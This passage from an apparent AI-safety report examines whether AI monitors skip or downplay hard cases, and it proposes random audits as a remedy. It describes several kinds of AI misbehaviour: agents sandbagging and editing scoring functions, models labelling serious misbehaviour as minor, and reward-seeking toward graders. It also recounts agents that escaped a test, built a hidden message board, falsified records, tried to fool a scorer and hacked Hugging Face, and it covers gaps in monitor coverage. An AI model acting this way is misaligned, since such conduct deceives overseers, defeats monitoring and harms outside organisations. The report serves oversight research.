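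Lee and colleagues started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas. They had a language model answer each one in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least two of the philosophers consistently wanted opposite outcomes. They then gave these to eight other models. On average, the models chose inaction in both versions of 30% of the dilemmas and action in both versions of 6%. A model that answered at random would do each 25% of the time, so the difference between the two rates is better evidence of a bias toward inaction than the 30% alone.

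When Lee and colleagues drew dilemmas at random from all the usable ones, the average rate of double inaction was only 17%. The models were therefore more likely to do nothing when moral theories disagreed, perhaps because a slight bias towards inaction matters most when nothing else decides the answer. A monitor with the same tendency would neglect hard cases. But unlike the deer dilemma, which is hard because people's values conflict, the audit-log request is hard because facts are missing, and a monitor can look for them.

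The 30% figure probably overstates the bias in the models that companies now use as monitors. Lee and colleagues compared two sizes of model in three families, and the larger model was less biased in each. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% in the smaller model and 11% in the larger one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6%, but it had the opposite problem: it chose to act in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas. The models also had to answer with a single word, whereas a monitor can reason before it gives a score.

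Reasoning helped only if it came before the answer. The average rate of double inaction fell when prompts had the models think step by step first, or state a moral principle before turning to the question. It rose when the models gave a tentative answer and then either argued against it or imagined the opposite version. Lee and colleagues suggest that if a model has already leaned towards inaction, its later reasoning may just justify that choice. If so, a monitor that scores a file before reasoning about it may be more likely to leave it closed. The two prompts that lowered the rate also made the models more likely to act in both versions, so they partly replaced a bias towards inaction with a bias towards action.

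In every question, "no" is the answer that favors inaction, so a model biased towards the word "no" would look the same as one that prefers inaction. Rewording half the questions so that "yes" favors inaction would distinguish the two.

Two versions of the audit-log case could also help distinguish omission bias from self-protection. In one, the file closes unless the monitor opens an investigation. In the other, an investigation will start in ten minutes unless the monitor cancels it, and the monitor will be held responsible for the finding. A monitor that merely prefers inaction would let the file close in the first version and let the investigation go ahead in the second, whereas a self-protective monitor would cancel the investigation.

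### Problems that no agent on a team owns

Diffusion of responsibility means that people do less about a problem when others could deal with it too. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether AI agents do the same. They gave one software task to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. They ran each setup with five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically about 30 times per model.

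The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% at $4,000 each, while discharging the rest at $500 each, comes to $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and savings. In the team, a manager split the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders.

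With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But more capable models don't always do worse in teams. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four.

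To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts from the sepsis task and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents noticed the harm but ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Across the five models, single agents' catch rate on the sepsis cases was 24 percentage points higher than teams', but adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

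The adjustment may exaggerate how much the behaviours explain. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to quote evidence. Trying to fix an unsafe program is also close to ending up with a safe one, so a strong relationship between the two is unsurprising. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

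Inability is still an unlikely explanation, because the same model did better alone. Self-protection is also unlikely, because the task did not penalize a coder for raising a problem. The coders probably treated the safety of the whole program as outside their assigned modules, which is a mandate gap. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assignment can be sensible, because an agent that goes beyond its task can also cause harm.

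The researchers also tested changes to how the team worked. The table shows the average increase in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team, and how much of that increase the three behaviours explained.

| Change to the team | Gain in cases caught | Share of gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 points | 74% |
| A written safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
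| One coder in charge of the whole program's safety | 26.4 points | 76% |
| The document and the safety lead together | 31.8 points | 62% |

The document barely affected how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. It seems to have made each coder more cautious within its own module. Only the document and safety lead together worked reliably for all the models.

Some of the changes that did not reliably close the gap are especially relevant to monitoring. In some teams, reviewers had to approve every module and were told to consider the safety of the whole system. These reviewers could only approve a module or send it back, which makes them much like monitors with a narrow mandate. In other teams, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety, or required coders to escalate any concern to the manager. The safety lead, by contrast, was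 one agent that had the whole program as its job and could change any file.

A team can also go wrong because its members defer to each other. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three models tasks from three standard tests, along with the simulated view of up to five other models that had settled on a wrong answer. The experiment had 22,500 runs. Without the other models' view, GPT-5.4 solved at least 98% of the tasks on each test. With the view of two other models, its accuracy fell to 43%, 23% and 9% on the three tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer.

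Despite its title, the paper is better evidence about conformity than about bystanders. A bystander may do nothing simply because others are present, but these models also saw what the others had supposedly concluded. Shehata and Li acknowledge that their set-up mixes the two influences. They describe the combined effect with the equation

*S = S₀ · e^(−(H/γ) · L)*

where *S* is the chance that the model sticks to its own conclusion, *S₀* is that chance with no colleagues, *H* is the difficulty of the task, *γ* is the model's resistance to pressure and *L* is the total pressure from its colleagues. If each colleague added the same pressure, each would reduce *S* by the same proportion. GPT-5.4's fall from 98% to 9% with two colleagues would then imply an accuracy of about 0.25% with five, but its actual accuracy with five was 8%. The equation can fit these results only if the later colleagues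 added almost no pressure. GPT-5.4 seems to have accepted a consensus as soon as there was one, rather than doing less with each extra colleague.

In one set of runs with two colleagues, the model's written reasoning was valid 68% of the time, but only 23% of its final answers were right. Similarly, a monitor that can see that earlier monitors cleared a file might mention the missing log entries in its reasoning but still score the request as routine. An operator could mistake this for self-protection. To check, the operator could delete the earlier verdicts and give the monitor the file again. Using several copies of one model as monitors may make the problem worse, since Shehata and Li found that models gave in more to colleagues from their own family than to a mixed group.

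### Calling serious cases minor

A monitor could start investigating a dangerous problem and still keep people from dealing with it by calling it minor, because reports of minor problems may never reach a person. The closest experiment concerns self-reports rather than reports on others. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6) a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour to either an AI monitor or a human one.

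Golchin and Wetter used 150 tasks that tempted the models to misbehave, such as maths problems that came with what looked like a leaked answer. Another model, GPT-5, then judged which runs contained misbehaviour that warranted a report. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of these cases. The rate rose to about 87% when the researchers required at least one use of the monitoring tools, and to about 147% when they made the model's evaluation depend on using the tools, whether or not there was anything to report. A rate above 100% means the models made more reports than there were cases to report.

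Golchin and Wetter's conclusion that models never report their high-severity misbehaviour is true only if severity means the label that the model itself chose. According to the paper's appendix, the models reported 478 cases that the judge rated as medium or high severity, but labelled 474 of them low.

In this experiment, a case counted as "severe" if the misbehaviour had shaped the model's final output, whether or not it was dangerous. Copying a leaked answer to a maths problem could therefore count as severe.

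In another version of the experiment, the models could report to an AI monitor or to a junior, senior or lead human monitor. Most reports went to the AI or the junior, and almost none to the lead. Golchin and Wetter infer that the models prefer lenient monitors. However, a model that judged a case to be minor would also have had a good reason not to take up the lead monitor's time.

These rates are a poor guide to how often monitors understate a problem, because they come from models reporting on themselves, which have an obvious conflict of interest. A monitor that reports on another agent may have no such conflict unless its own score depends on the finding. The rates do show that counting reports can be misleading, since an operator who did so would have seen a ninefold improvement between the optional and incentivized conditions even though the severity labels were almost useless.

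Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* presents four case studies of frontier models, which include the falsification of AI-monitoring labels. A false label can hide a case better than a closed file can, because it makes the case look already dealt with. The SEC's examinations of Madoff reassured investors in a similar way.

### Misses that come from lack of ability

Models miss a good deal of misbehaviour even when they have nothing to gain by missing it. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had five models (GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) look for misbehaviour in AI agents' logs that human reviewers had already labelled. The logs came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The five models looked for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly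 to hide an ability).

With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless logs, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Some of the reward hacking was easy to recognise. For example, every auditor flagged a log in which OpenAI's o3 model edited the function that scored its work so that it would always pass, and explained this in its chain of thought.

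The best auditors missed about one sandbagging case in five, even though the test did not penalize them for wrong findings. So if an operator's monitor missed a fifth of such cases, that alone would be no reason to suspect avoidance. To show avoidance, the operator would have to show that the same monitor missed fewer cases when wrong findings were not penalized.

Whether a case counts as a miss also depends on the operator's threshold. Hall and Thompson found that catching more real problems meant accepting more false alarms. So an operator with few staff may choose a threshold that lets some real problems through, and those misses reflect the operator's choice rather than the monitor's.

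The false alarms are also evidence against the idea that models generally stay silent to be safe. But these auditors faced no penalty for false alarms, and in the worked model an overseer with no such penalty tends to flag anything doubtful. A monitor that flags too much under these conditions could still flag too little when false alarms are penalized.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect they could have changed this by rewording the prompt, which suggests refusal rather than avoidance.

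A monitor may also miss a case because it believes the account of the agent it is reviewing. METR used AI agents to help read about 1,300 transcripts from the agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to Hall and Thompson, METR's investigators warned that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. In the backup example, such a monitor would accept the agent's claim that the audit log had filled the disk and see nothing to investigate.

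Some judgements are hard for models even when they have all the evidence. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The experienced researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the final 92 pairs include only judgements in which they had strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would have scored 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced human researcher would score 77%. With only 92 pairs, luck could easily have moved the model's score by ten points in either direction.

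TASTE tests models on comparing research proposals, not on monitoring, and its correct answers are only what the researchers preferred. But the pairs resemble hard cases in that even experts often disagree about them. A monitor that performed this badly on ambiguous files would make many mistakes even if it didn't avoid any files. It might also leave some files to people because it had correctly estimated its own ability. That would not always be a good reason to leave a file closed, since in the worked model society gained from an investigation with only a small chance of catching a real problem.

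### Training a model to please its grader

A monitor can protect itself only if its behaviour depends on what it expects its grader to reward or penalize. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They use "grader" to mean whatever judges the model's output, such as a scoring program during training or a monitor after deployment.

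The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, because a model told the grader's preferences in the prompt might have disbelieved them or realised that it was in a test. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

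The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the grader description therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the documents concerned coding style, such as whether the grader preferred double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more often with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the results changed much less during training, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to any preference it had read about. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training that taught it to cheat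 on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86.

These results make self-protective avoidance more plausible. If a company penalizes a monitor for wrong findings during training, the monitor might learn a fixed habit of leaving hard files unopened, but it might also learn to predict what its grader will penalize and adjust its behavior. It could then investigate thoroughly when it expected someone to check the files it left unopened, and skip hard files when it did not. This sensitivity could also help the operator, because a monitor that expected a reward for opening hard files would have a reason to open them.

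The experiment differs from monitoring in several ways. The o3 versions did coding tasks rather than reviewing another agent, and breaking a promise in a test harms nobody. A company would also normally give a model safety training before deploying it, although Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may not remove reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what its grader wants can score as well as one that does the right thing for its own sake, so the training cannot penalize the difference in motive.

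Other models have changed their work to escape scrutiny. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was an agent under review, not a monitor, but it acted on a prediction about what would attract criticism.

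A monitor's written reasoning would not always reveal such a calculation. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted to please the grader without mentioning it. Anthropic found its monitors' reasoning reasonably faithful, but people who read that reasoning may still miss some avoidance.

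### Penalizing a monitor directly

An experiment that penalized a monitor and then offered it hard cases would test the hypothesis much more directly, but possibly nobody has published one.

The test with two batches of 1,000 copies states the penalty in the monitor's instructions, and Højmark and colleagues' work suggests this could be a flaw. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised a stated conflict between the grader and the users as a test, and wrote its code the way the users wanted. A monitor that read "a wrong finding will lose you 10 points" might likewise recognise a test and investigate everything. It would then behave the same way in both batches, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that penalties had no effect.

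Researchers could instead train two copies of a monitor on different sets of invented documents. One set would describe a company that replaces monitors after wrong findings, and the other would describe a company that keeps them. Both sets would describe the same harm from a missed attack. The researchers would then give both copies the same hard and easy files, with equally serious consequences at stake in each kind. If the hypothesis is right, the copy expecting replacement will open fewer of the hard files than the other copy, and the difference will be much smaller for the easy ones.

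If each copy handled 300 hard files and one opened 80% of them while the other opened 70%, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The files would have to differ, since 300 runs on the audit-log case would show only how the monitor treats that case. The researchers should also have people rate how serious each file is, because Golchin and Wetter's models called nearly everything minor.

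## What deployed AI monitors have covered and missed

During 2026, AI companies published some figures on the monitors they run, and outside researchers checked a few of them. The most detailed evidence comes from a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This evidence shows where some dangerous cases got lost, but nobody collected it to find out whether monitors avoid cases.

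### How much the monitors read

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, the work its staff give to coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's chain of thought, and the system sent more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. The unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

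By then the monitor had been running for five months and had read tens of millions of trajectories, the records of an agent's work on a task. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, no real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, many of them from staff testing the system. If the monitor read 30 million trajectories, about one in 30,000 triggered a moderate alert.

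So few alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor worked is that it flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, along with others they hadn't. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because employees report only what they notice. Suppose agents caused 100 problems and employees reported the 20 most obvious. A monitor that flagged those 20 and 10 more would have caught everything employees reported and still missed 70.

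The 99.9% figure also covers only coding. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from agents running on the company's best models was eligible for monitoring. Coverage of internal Codex agents was higher, at 99.2%, but this leaves out eight times as much as OpenAI's March figure did, although the two may not have counted the same traffic. When the review began, the monitor did not cover any reinforcement-learning runs.

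METR estimated that from May to July, a fault in OpenAI's monitoring system left unread about 10% of the Codex traffic eligible for monitoring, so the monitor probably read about 89% of all Codex traffic in those months. OpenAI's staff had spotted the fault before METR's review and fixed it during the review.

METR had run a smaller exercise at Anthropic in March. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring and found several weaknesses unknown to Anthropic. One was that some cloud computing jobs were not monitored, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). METR was concerned that agents could run there unnoticed, but its tester found that the models of the time were too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage. The Anthropic agent that deleted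 a large number of computing jobs was also unmonitored.

The later stages of monitoring can only act on cases the monitor receives. If a monitor receives between 75% and 94% of dangerous cases, and each of the four later stages works 90% of the time, the chance that anyone deals with a problem is between 49% and 62%. This assumes dangerous cases are spread evenly across the traffic, but in July 2026 they were concentrated in a part of OpenAI's research that its reasoning monitors did not read.

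### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they took internal credentials from Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories.

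Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many were already confident that their tasks could not be done.

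The agents were open about this in their written reasoning. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, but joined in because they thought the cheating research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. The case was therefore dangerous but not especially hard for a monitor that could read their reasoning. It was harder to judge from network activity alone, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to try to hack things.

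### Warnings before and after the break-in

OpenAI's staff had their first warning in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. An internal team saw that agents in training runs had started leaving notes for one another on the same package service, and that some had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI has not described what the team did in response.

A security alert followed on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided not to stop the run. They had also worked out that the agents were using the package service to leave messages and to reach other parts of the network. They may not have known that agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before. The agents kept that control for another week, until their heavy use crashed the service on 4 July.

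The crash led to another alert on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that agents had taken over the service, so they shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The company also told the service's developer about the flaw. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that there was a message board or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again and built a new board.

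Staff had some reason to be relaxed on 27 June. A tool that looks for hacking will often go off during a hacking test, and stopping the test every time would mean never getting a result. But their findings were more serious than a routine alert, because the agents had got outside the area the test was meant to keep them in. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

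Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the attack, which came from tests that OpenAI launched on or after 7 July. Sharing what was known about the message board might have helped more. A team knew about it in May and responders knew in June, but the people in charge in July did not. The SEC had a similar problem when two of its offices examined Madoff at the same time without telling each other.

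Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had broken into its network. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity on the package service. About five and a half hours later, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July they connected OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

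Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off this last alert, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If they hadn't attacked OpenAI, it might have taken longer to discover its role in the Hugging Face attack, although Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server.

A tool alerted OpenAI's on-call staff during the June run, but they let the run continue. OpenAI has not published their reasons. They may have feared blame for interrupting important research over a false alarm, or just thought the test was under control.

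### Monitors assigned to other work

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it used them mainly on internal coding and not on research work such as training and testing. So in July, the company was monitoring nearly all of its coding agents while hundreds of other agents planned an attack in writing. Nobody had assigned those agents' transcripts to the monitors, so this was a gap in the monitors' mandate and not a case of monitors skipping transcripts they were supposed to read.

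Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues instead that monitoring a model's reasoning offers little practical protection, because a warning sign that may be clear in one transcript is of little use if staff have to find it among millions. Küsters relied on a conference talk that OpenAI's staff gave on 5 August, and thought that the message board was discovered only because of the July crash. The company's fuller account, published three weeks later, shows that staff saw the board in May and again in June.

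The incident is weak evidence against reasoning monitors, since they were not monitoring these agents. But the worry that alerts will overwhelm staff is reasonable. If agents produce 200,000 transcripts a day and ten are serious, a monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will produce about 209 alerts. Only about 4% of these will be real. OpenAI's coding monitor raised far fewer moderate alerts than that, so heavy traffic doesn't have to overwhelm staff, though a high alert threshold may partly explain the low number.

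OpenAI has since extended its reasoning monitors to training and testing. OpenAI says the current system would have caught the early activity and paged security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company also ran Auto-review, the system that approves or denies Codex agents' actions, on some of the transcripts. In these preliminary tests, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

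Both claims are plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew which transcripts mattered, and it had improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour after seeing the incident. It did not publish how many false alarms the new system would have raised over the same days. METR's agreement with the company did not cover checking such claims.

An earlier alert might not have been enough, either. Staff received the June alert two weeks before the breach, but no one decided to stop the experiment. OpenAI has changed its rules on when staff should pause an experiment, which may matter as much as the wider coverage.

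### When AI systems investigated the attack

One AI monitor, belonging to the victim, Hugging Face, did catch the attack in time to help. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security data, and the company first noticed the break-in when this system connected several signals. The system's job was to look for intruders, so the attack was clearly within its mandate.

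Hugging Face then wanted AI agents to rebuild the timeline of the intrusion and identify which credentials the attackers had touched. Its log contained more than 17,000 events, some of which the attackers had apparently staged as decoys. Commercial models' guardrails blocked the attack code in the log, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own computers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

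This refusal did limited damage because people were watching and could use another model. An automatic monitor might record an error and move on to the next file. If its operator counted unprocessed files as harmless, the attack log would go unnoticed among thousands of routine ones.

Like the avoidance this report examines, refusal of this kind may leave a monitor with strict safety rules least able to examine some of the most dangerous cases. The log of a serious attack is full of material that triggers guardrails, unlike a log of harmless office work. The monitor may refuse even when nobody has penalised it for a mistake, so changing how it is scored would do little. The operator would have to give it permission to read attack code.

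METR's investigators also relied on AI, because they had only six days at OpenAI to get through the transcripts. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They read the transcripts mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reported no sign that Sol covered for the other agents, but found that it missed things.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search for transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. It found 96, or about 7%. The investigators then found several it had missed, including one from the agent that had set up the message board. METR thinks the model missed most of these because the falsification was complicated and took place in background processes that the model struggled to follow, which would make them failures of ability.

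Another search shows how much the wording of a monitor's task can matter. METR had a model look for agents that were interested in tampering with their transcripts, and it found clear interest in at least 20% of them. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, had found around 50%. The model seems to have interpreted its instruction narrowly, so it may have done what it thought the investigators wanted and still left out many cases they would have wanted to see.

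### What companies have to disclose

Outsiders can judge a company's monitors only by what the company reveals, and it is unclear how much the law requires it to reveal. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

Küsters argues that the Hugging Face incident probably fell outside this duty. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to models already on it. The main model in the attack was unreleased, and OpenAI was running an internal test. If Küsters is right, the Act exempts the stage when companies run their riskiest tests.

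The exemption may not apply to this attack. It does not cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) reported that lawyers were unsure how to treat a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 to customers, although the agents in the test ran with fewer safeguards than the commercial version.

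*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about it. The Commission then began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats as the first real test of the rules. The Commission was still questioning the companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The claim that the incident fell outside the Act is therefore unsettled, but the doubt has not stopped the Commission from investigating.

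Reporting has been patchy in other cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a disused website in the spring and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes another incident that the company had not formally reported, though the AI Office knew about it. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

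A company that invites outside investigators can still decide what they examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's own report and one by the outside investigators METR and Redwood, published the same day. OpenAI had limited the outside investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the sighting in May and the detection on 19 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation. As a result, the only account of what staff did after each alert comes from OpenAI.

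OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The company invited the investigators back twice and gave them fuller data when they pointed out gaps.

METR acknowledged that two concerns had affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although it stood by its conclusions. It depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from calling in investigators after future incidents. This is mild compared with leaving a case closed, but METR, a human organisation, is a clear example of an overseer with something to lose from its findings.

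### Whether any AI protected itself

The table sorts the failures by their most likely explanation. It also shows whether an AI monitor examined each case, because a monitor can't avoid a case it never receives.

| Failure | Likeliest explanation | Did an AI monitor examine the case? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not read the hacking-test agents | Outside the mandate | No |
| Anthropic's cloud jobs and OpenAI's training runs went unmonitored | Outside the mandate | No |
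| A fault hid about 10% of eligible Codex traffic | The monitor never received the records | No |
| The sighting in late May led to no known response | People did not act | None disclosed |
| The test run continued after the alert on 27 June | People did not act | None disclosed |
| Testing resumed on 7 July although leaders did not know about the message board | People acted on only part of the problem | None disclosed |
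| Commercial models did not process Hugging Face's attack log | Refusal | No, guardrails blocked it |
| METR's AI reader missed some falsified transcripts | Inability | Yes |

None of these cases is good evidence that an AI monitor protected itself. In the one row where an AI examined the case and missed the problem, the complexity of the material is enough to explain the miss, and METR did not mention any penalty for mistakes. Anthropic's monitor flagged two mass deletions of computing jobs, but the flags never reached a researcher. The company blamed a later filter that concentrated on other risks.

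Hugging Face's monitor helped expose a very serious attack, and OpenAI's monitors flagged the same attack when the company replayed the transcripts. These successes are some evidence against avoidance, but neither company has said what penalty, if any, its monitor faced for a wrong finding, so they don't show what a monitor would do if it expected one. The replayed cases were also easy because the agents reasoned openly, and theory predicts avoidance mainly in hard cases.

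OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level, which could happen if it avoided trouble by rating serious cases as moderate. The models that Golchin and Wetter tested labelled nearly all of their own serious misbehaviour as minor. But the same counts would appear if no agent had schemed. OpenAI could help to settle this by planting test cases that its staff agree belong at the highest level and publishing how many the monitor puts there.

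The clearest signs of self-protection in the record come from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had seen the answer to its task by cheating, so some warned newcomers not to look at answers that others had worked out. This resembles the deliberate ignorance that McGoey described in officials, because the agents were avoiding information that could count against them if a record showed they had seen it. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check.

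These agents were taking a test, not monitoring anyone, and they did not consistently act selfishly. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. But their behaviour shows that current models can work out how a record might count against them and choose not to look at something for that reason. A monitor that did the same would close the file without raising an alert. Nobody outside the company would see that file, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the cases that its monitors decided not to pursue.

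## Rewards and audits that make hard cases worth opening

A company's staff can review the cases its monitor did not investigate, even if the company never publishes them. If the company also scores the monitor on what the staff find, skipping a hard case becomes riskier for the monitor.

### How many closed files to audit

In the worked model's hard case, the monitor expects to lose 3.88 by opening the file and only 0.50 by leaving it closed, because the chance of tracing a miss to a closed file is 0.05. If that chance is *d₀* instead, the expected loss from leaving the file closed is 10 × *d₀*, so the monitor does better to open it once *d₀* exceeds about 0.39. If the chance stays at 0.05, the penalty for a miss in a closed file has to rise from 100 to about 776 to make opening the better choice. The increase must apply only to closed files, since a higher penalty for every traced miss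 would backfire.

Random audits raise the chance that an ignored problem is traced back to the monitor. The operator picks closed files at random, investigates them independently, and lowers the monitor's score for each problem it left alone. The investigation could use a person, a different model, or evidence from outside the transcript. For the backup agent, an auditor could measure what was filling the disk instead of rereading the agent's explanation.

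If the operator audits a share *a* of the closed files, and an audit finds a real problem with chance *h*, the tracing chance becomes

*d₀ = 0.05 + 0.95 × a × h*

An auditor who finds every problem would have to check about 36% of the closed files, and one who finds 60% of problems, as the monitor does, would have to check about 59%. The operator can audit fewer files if it raises the penalty for missing a problem in a closed file, as the table shows.

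| Share of closed files audited | Penalty increase needed if audits find every problem | Penalty increase needed if audits find 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 5% | 4.0 times | 4.9 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 3.6 times |
| 20% | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |

These rates apply to the suspicious files the monitor left closed, which are a tiny part of a company's traffic. If first scoring picks out 100 hard files a day and the monitor leaves them all closed, a 36% rate means 36 audits a day. If the monitor opens 95 of them, the same rate means about two. A monitor could avoid these audits by giving hard files first scores too low for them to be picked out, so the operator should also sample low-scoring files, at a lower rate.

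Reducing the penalty for honest mistakes also helps. If the monitor lost 50 instead of 100 for wrongly clearing an agent after an investigation, it would open the hard file once the tracing chance passed 0.21, and a perfect auditor would have to check only 17% of closed files.

Auditing a deployed monitor does not usually change the model, so the operator has to use the audits in training, use them to choose between monitors, or tell the monitor in its instructions that audits happen.

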